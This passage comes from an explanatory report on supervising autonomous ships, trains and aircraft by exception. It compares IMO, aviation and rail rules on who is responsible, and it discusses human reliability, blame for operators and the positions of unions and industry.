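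The disagreement about human reliability matters more as detection improves. With $m$ at 0.01, changing $h$ from 0.04 to 0.16 raises the harm in the model only from 2.1 to 2.3 events per 100,000 hours. If better detection reduced $m$ to 0.0001, the same change would more than triple the harm. A company with poor detection can therefore wait to resolve the disagreement, but it will need a much better estimate of human reliability once it has nearly solved detection.

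Experiments could replace some of this judgement, but they need many more participants than researchers have usually recruited. Even if all 32 participants in the simulator study by Veitch and colleagues had handled an event successfully, this would show only that $h$ was below about 9% for that event and control room. ROCs could learn more by pooling their records of drills and real takeovers, including how much time the operator had and how many other vehicles they were handling. The companies would have to agree beforehand on what counts as a failed takeover. Otherwise, one might count only collisions, while another also counts late responses where the fallback prevented harm.

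## Can a human be responsible and yet act only on exceptions?

Captains of ordinary cargo ships have long been responsible for their ships even while asleep, relying on the officer on the bridge to call them when something needs a decision. But that officer is awake and qualified, and has legal duties too. On an uncrewed ship, software would do the officer's job, and software can't hold a certificate or answer to a court.

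### What IMO expects of the human

The IMO defines an autonomous process as one that needs no human intervention under specified conditions. But under paragraph 8.7.2 of the code for autonomous ships, the people responsible for operating the ship should "always be able and prepared to take over" its autonomous functions, "without risk to the outcome of the task". Under paragraph 8.7.4, they should also have "ample time" and enough information to understand the situation.

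No takeover is free of risk, so paragraph 8.7.2, read literally, sets a standard that no company could prove it had met. Paragraph 14.2.2 is more useful to operators. Under it, a company should not give remote operators any task they can't carry out safely and effectively from the remote operations centre (ROC). For example, if nobody ashore can release the gas that smothers an engine-room fire, the company should not make the remote operator responsible for releasing it.

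One human master should be responsible for the ship at all times and have the means to intervene. Several masters may take turns during a voyage. The master may work from a remote operations centre (ROC), but if anyone is on board, the master should be on board too.

Under this rule, the owners of the Norwegian ships could not move the captain ashore while a technician stayed on board, so the captain would be the last to leave. The rule is also awkward for an uncrewed ship that picks up survivors from the water. The survivors are then persons on board, so the master should be with them, but may be in an office a thousand kilometres away. The drafters presumably didn't intend this. A repair team could include a qualified master who takes command on boarding, but that would add a change of command to the emergency that brought the team there.

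### Do the provisions contradict each other?

Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, argues that requiring human oversight seems to contradict the definition of autonomy. She questions whether any function could be completely autonomous in practice under the code, especially as the IMO also requires a minimum number of staff. She worked from a late draft, but the adopted code still contains the provisions she criticises.

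A human can be responsible for a ship and act only on exceptions if autonomy is limited to individual functions. Software can steer around traffic without help in clear weather while a master remains responsible for the voyage, as a captain does while asleep. IMO's definition supports this reading, because it covers processes and equipment and applies only under specified conditions.

This answers Friedman's logical objection but leaves a practical problem, which da Luz calls a "capability gap" in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*. A company can name a master who lacks the information, time, authority or controls to do the job. The sleeping captain relies on an officer with a defined share of the work, but IMO has no equivalent rules for a master who relies on software. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*,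 governments agreed that at this stage the code did not need separate provisions on delegating the master's tasks.

A ship's master can have a duty to rescue people at sea but lack the means to do it. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, governments must require masters to help people in danger. As da Luz points out, a master ashore can do this only if the ship has equipment that works without a crew. Even a well-qualified master can't rescue people from the water if the ship has no way to lift them out.

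Friedman also notes that the convention describes pollution as something humans introduce into the sea, and asks whether a spill caused by an autonomous ship would count. It probably would, because the convention includes pollution that humans introduce indirectly, and people would have built the ship and sent it out.

### Keeping watch from somewhere else

Existing watchkeeping rules assume the officer is on the ship. The international convention on seafarers' training requires the officer in charge of a navigational watch to be on the bridge or in a directly associated place, such as the chartroom. IMO's code lets a government treat an ROC as such a place. One delegation objected that nobody yet had enough experience of ROCs to decide this.

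If a government accepts the ROC as part of the bridge, that only moves the watch ashore. An officer in the chartroom is still on watch, so this provision supports remote operation more than supervision by exception. IMO also calls for "an appropriate and effective watch" but doesn't define how often the operator has to look at the ship. But an operator who was always watching would have less need for alerts or for ample time to catch up, so the code seems to leave room for one who waits for an alert. Each government has to decide whether to allow this.

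The code also doesn't settle whether one master can command several ships. Nautilus International's *Union gets results for seafarer safety at IMO committee* (2025) reports that governments postponed proposals to allow this until after the code's adoption and a period of gathering experience. The answer could change the economics considerably, because requiring a master for every ship would add at least one employee per ship, more than twice the 0.4 operators per ship needed when each desk handles twelve ships.

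### A voluntary code with a disputed timetable

The code has been in effect since 1 July 2026, but governments don't have to apply it. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), work on a mandatory version is due to begin in 2028, with adoption by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations called this schedule unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The working group acknowledged that 2032 was ambitious but kept the 2030 adoption target, which it may revisit.

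The code covers cargo ships subject to the main safety convention, SOLAS, which generally means ships of at least 500 gross tons on international voyages. The seven Norwegian and Japanese ships sail domestic routes, so the code does not automatically apply to them. Their governments can still use it and share what they learn, as Japan has done with its trials.

Before making the rules mandatory, IMO wants an *experience-building phase*, in which governments and companies report how the voluntary code works in practice. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) describes the purpose of this phase as collecting and analysing data to find out where the code needs changing. In May the working group ran out of time to discuss how to organise the phase, so governments have yet to decide on a framework, a reporting form or the data to collect. The next session runs from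 14 to 18 December 2026, according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026).

That choice of data will matter a great deal. One Sea, an association of companies working on autonomous shipping, has proposed standardised data and strict deadlines. Da Luz wants the phase to test transfers of command, poor connections, alerts from several ships at once and attempts to override the system under time pressure. He expects near misses and failed interventions to be more informative than routine voyages. Companies have little reason to volunteer such records if regulators or courts may use them against their staff, so the framework probably also needs to protect those who report.

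### Pilots have to keep monitoring

Aviation law also puts one person in charge, but gives that person less freedom to stop watching. In the United States, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft and has final authority over its operation, whether or not the autopilot is on. When the weather allows, whoever operates the aircraft must keep a lookout for other traffic, even if controllers are keeping aircraft apart.

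EU law defines a remote pilot as the person responsible for conducting the flight safely, either by operating the controls or, during automatic flight, by monitoring the aircraft's course and remaining able to change it at any time. It defines an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot cannot intervene. Supervision by exception fits neither definition, because the pilot can intervene but isn't monitoring.

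In August 2025, the FAA proposed rules for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight that would shift some responsibility from the individual pilot to the company. The company would appoint a supervisor responsible for the whole operation and flight coordinators to oversee the aircraft, instead of a traditional pilot for each one. The proposal covered aircraft weighing up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kg). A Caravan can weigh more than six times as much, so Reliable Robotics can't use these rules for its cargo flights.

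### Railways: approve the company or require a crew

Australia's rail safety law has no equivalent of a ship's master. A company needs accreditation, and to get it must show the regulator that it can manage its railway's risks through a safety management system. It must keep those risks as low as reasonably practicable and cannot transfer this duty. Its senior managers must check that it complies, and workers, including controllers, must take reasonable care.

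Rio Tinto could therefore remove its drivers without naming a controller as the person in charge of each train, but it had to satisfy the regulator that the whole system was safe. This arrangement suits supervision by exception because the company remains responsible for a train even when nobody is watching it. A controller who makes a careless mistake can still be at fault.

By contrast, the US Federal Railroad Administration adopted a rule in April 2024 that generally requires at least two crew members on a train. The rule allows exceptions and sets out a procedure for companies that want to use one. Railway companies challenged it in a federal appeals court, so anyone planning around it would need to check whether it is still in force. A driverless train like Rio Tinto's would depart from the rule much further than a train with one driver.

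| Rules | Who is responsible for the trip | Can the operator stop watching? |
|---|---|---|
| Australian rail law | The accredited company, with separate duties for managers and workers | Yes, if the safety system the regulator has accepted allows it |
| US crew-size rule of 2024 | The railway, usually with two people on the train | Not in the way Rio Tinto's controllers can |
| IMO's voluntary code | One master at a time | Possibly, if the government responsible for the ship agrees |
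| US rules for an aircraft the size of a Caravan | The pilot in command | No |
| EU rules for uncrewed aircraft | The remote pilot, alongside the company | No, the pilot must monitor automatic flight |

Of these, only the Australian rules have clearly accommodated a large freight operation in which the operator doesn't have to watch continuously. This may be due as much to the nature of trains as to the law, since a regulator can more easily accept an operator who isn't watching if the vehicle can stop and wait.

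### Who gets the blame?

Keeping a human in charge may also give everyone else someone to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared the operators of automated systems to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company that built it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the operators thought it was closed because an indicator in the control room showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. Much of the early blame fell on them.

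The BOAUT project's University of York team raised the same concern about ROCs, warning that people could unfairly blame remote operators for an automation breakdown when the operators had no meaningful influence over the situation. Hardly anyone yet supervises uncrewed cargo ships, so the warning is about a possible risk rather than recorded cases.

A car accident shows how the law can treat a human backup. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's original emergency braking while its own software was driving. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but they charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment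 in 2023.

The driver was partly to blame, because her job was to watch the road and she could probably have stopped in time. An operator who supervises by exception, however, has been told by the company that they can attend to other things until the system raises an alert. If it never raised one, it makes little sense to blame the operator for not noticing the danger.

Courts don't always blame the person closest to an accident. In July 2013, a train carrying crude oil ran away and exploded in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, killing 47 people. Its only driver had left it for the night with too few handbrakes set. Prosecutors charged him, a traffic controller and a manager with criminal negligence, and a jury acquitted all three. Canada's accident investigators identified 18 causes and contributing factors, several of them involving the company's management and the government's oversight of it.

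### Why keep one person in charge?

There is still a good case for making one person responsible. In an emergency, someone has to choose between bad options quickly, and the coastguard needs to know whom to call. If the software supplier, the remote operations centre and the shipowner each control part of the ship, each can wait for the others to act.

A master can also refuse an order from the company. The IMO says a company's safety management system should preserve the master's "overriding authority", which lets a master keep a ship in port when the company wants it to sail. An operator with responsibility but no such authority could take the blame for a voyage they had no power to stop.

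These arguments support giving one person authority, but they don't require that person to take the blame for every failure. Da Luz distinguishes a master's operational responsibility from legal liability, which the code doesn't settle. In the IMO debate, one government raised the possibility of *strict liability* for more autonomous ships. The liable party, such as the shipowner, would then have to pay for damage even if nobody was at fault. Victims would no longer need to prove that an operator made a mistake, which removes one reason to look for a person to blame. Strict liability would not stop a prosecutor from charging the operator or the company from firing them.

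Before judging an operator's decision, an investigator should establish four things:

- The system raised an alert.
- The alert left enough time for a competent person to take over.
- The operator's screens showed the information needed to understand the problem.
- The operator had a working control that could have prevented the harm.

If any of these was missing, the design or the staffing is at least partly the cause. If a ship collides because its operator was busy with another of their twelve ships, the company that assigned all twelve to one person is more responsible than the operator.

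Investigators can check these conditions only if the company has kept the right records. IMO wants logs detailed enough to reconstruct both remote operations and automated decisions. As well as the ship's data, investigators need a record of what was on the operator's screen at the time and which other ships were calling.

### What unions and companies want

Nautilus International, a seafarers' union, argued throughout the IMO negotiations that the master should be on board whenever anyone else is, and governments agreed. The best reason for the rule is that people in danger on a ship need someone with them who has the authority to act, and an order to abandon ship is hard to give remotely. But the rule also prevents a company from leaving a technician alone on board, so it could encourage companies to go straight from a crew of two to none.

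Two seafarers' organisations, the international transport workers' federation and the shipmasters' federation, also co-sponsored Germany's *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (2025), along with the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom. The Cook Islands asked how IMO would secure a fair transition to other work for the many seafarers from developing countries. IMO's code deals with safety and does not address this, although it could have a large effect on jobs.

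The US Air Line Pilots Association campaigns to keep at least two pilots in airliner cockpits, and its European counterpart has opposed reducing crews during cruise. Their strongest argument, which the European study of reduced crews supports, is that a second pilot catches the first one's mistakes and lapses. For a small freighter that already flies with one pilot, the better argument for keeping that pilot is that someone on board can still act when the data link fails.

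US rail unions want two people on freight trains mainly because of what happens after a train stops. One can stay in the cab while the other walks along the train to look for damage, or uncouples wagons to let an ambulance through a blocked crossing. Rio Tinto's response teams do some of this work in the Pilbara, but they have to drive to the train first. The railways reply that nobody has shown two-person crews to be safer. The Federal Railroad Administration acknowledged in 2016 that it had no conclusive statistics either way. That weakens the safety case for requiring two people on every train, but it doesn't show that one is enough.

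Companies and the firms that certify their ships have become more cautious about removing people altogether. In *MASS Momentum* (Kei, 2026), a vice-president of the classification society ABS describes a shift from early ideas of fully unmanned ships to a range of supervised and remotely supported operations. ABS earns money from approving all these kinds of ship, but the projects in Norway and Japan fit his description.

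The companies' best argument against requiring constant monitoring is that people are bad at it. Automatic detection, a good fallback and an operator who is fresh when the alert comes could be safer than constant monitoring. But a company that tells operators they don't need to watch has to accept responsibility for every exception its system fails to report.
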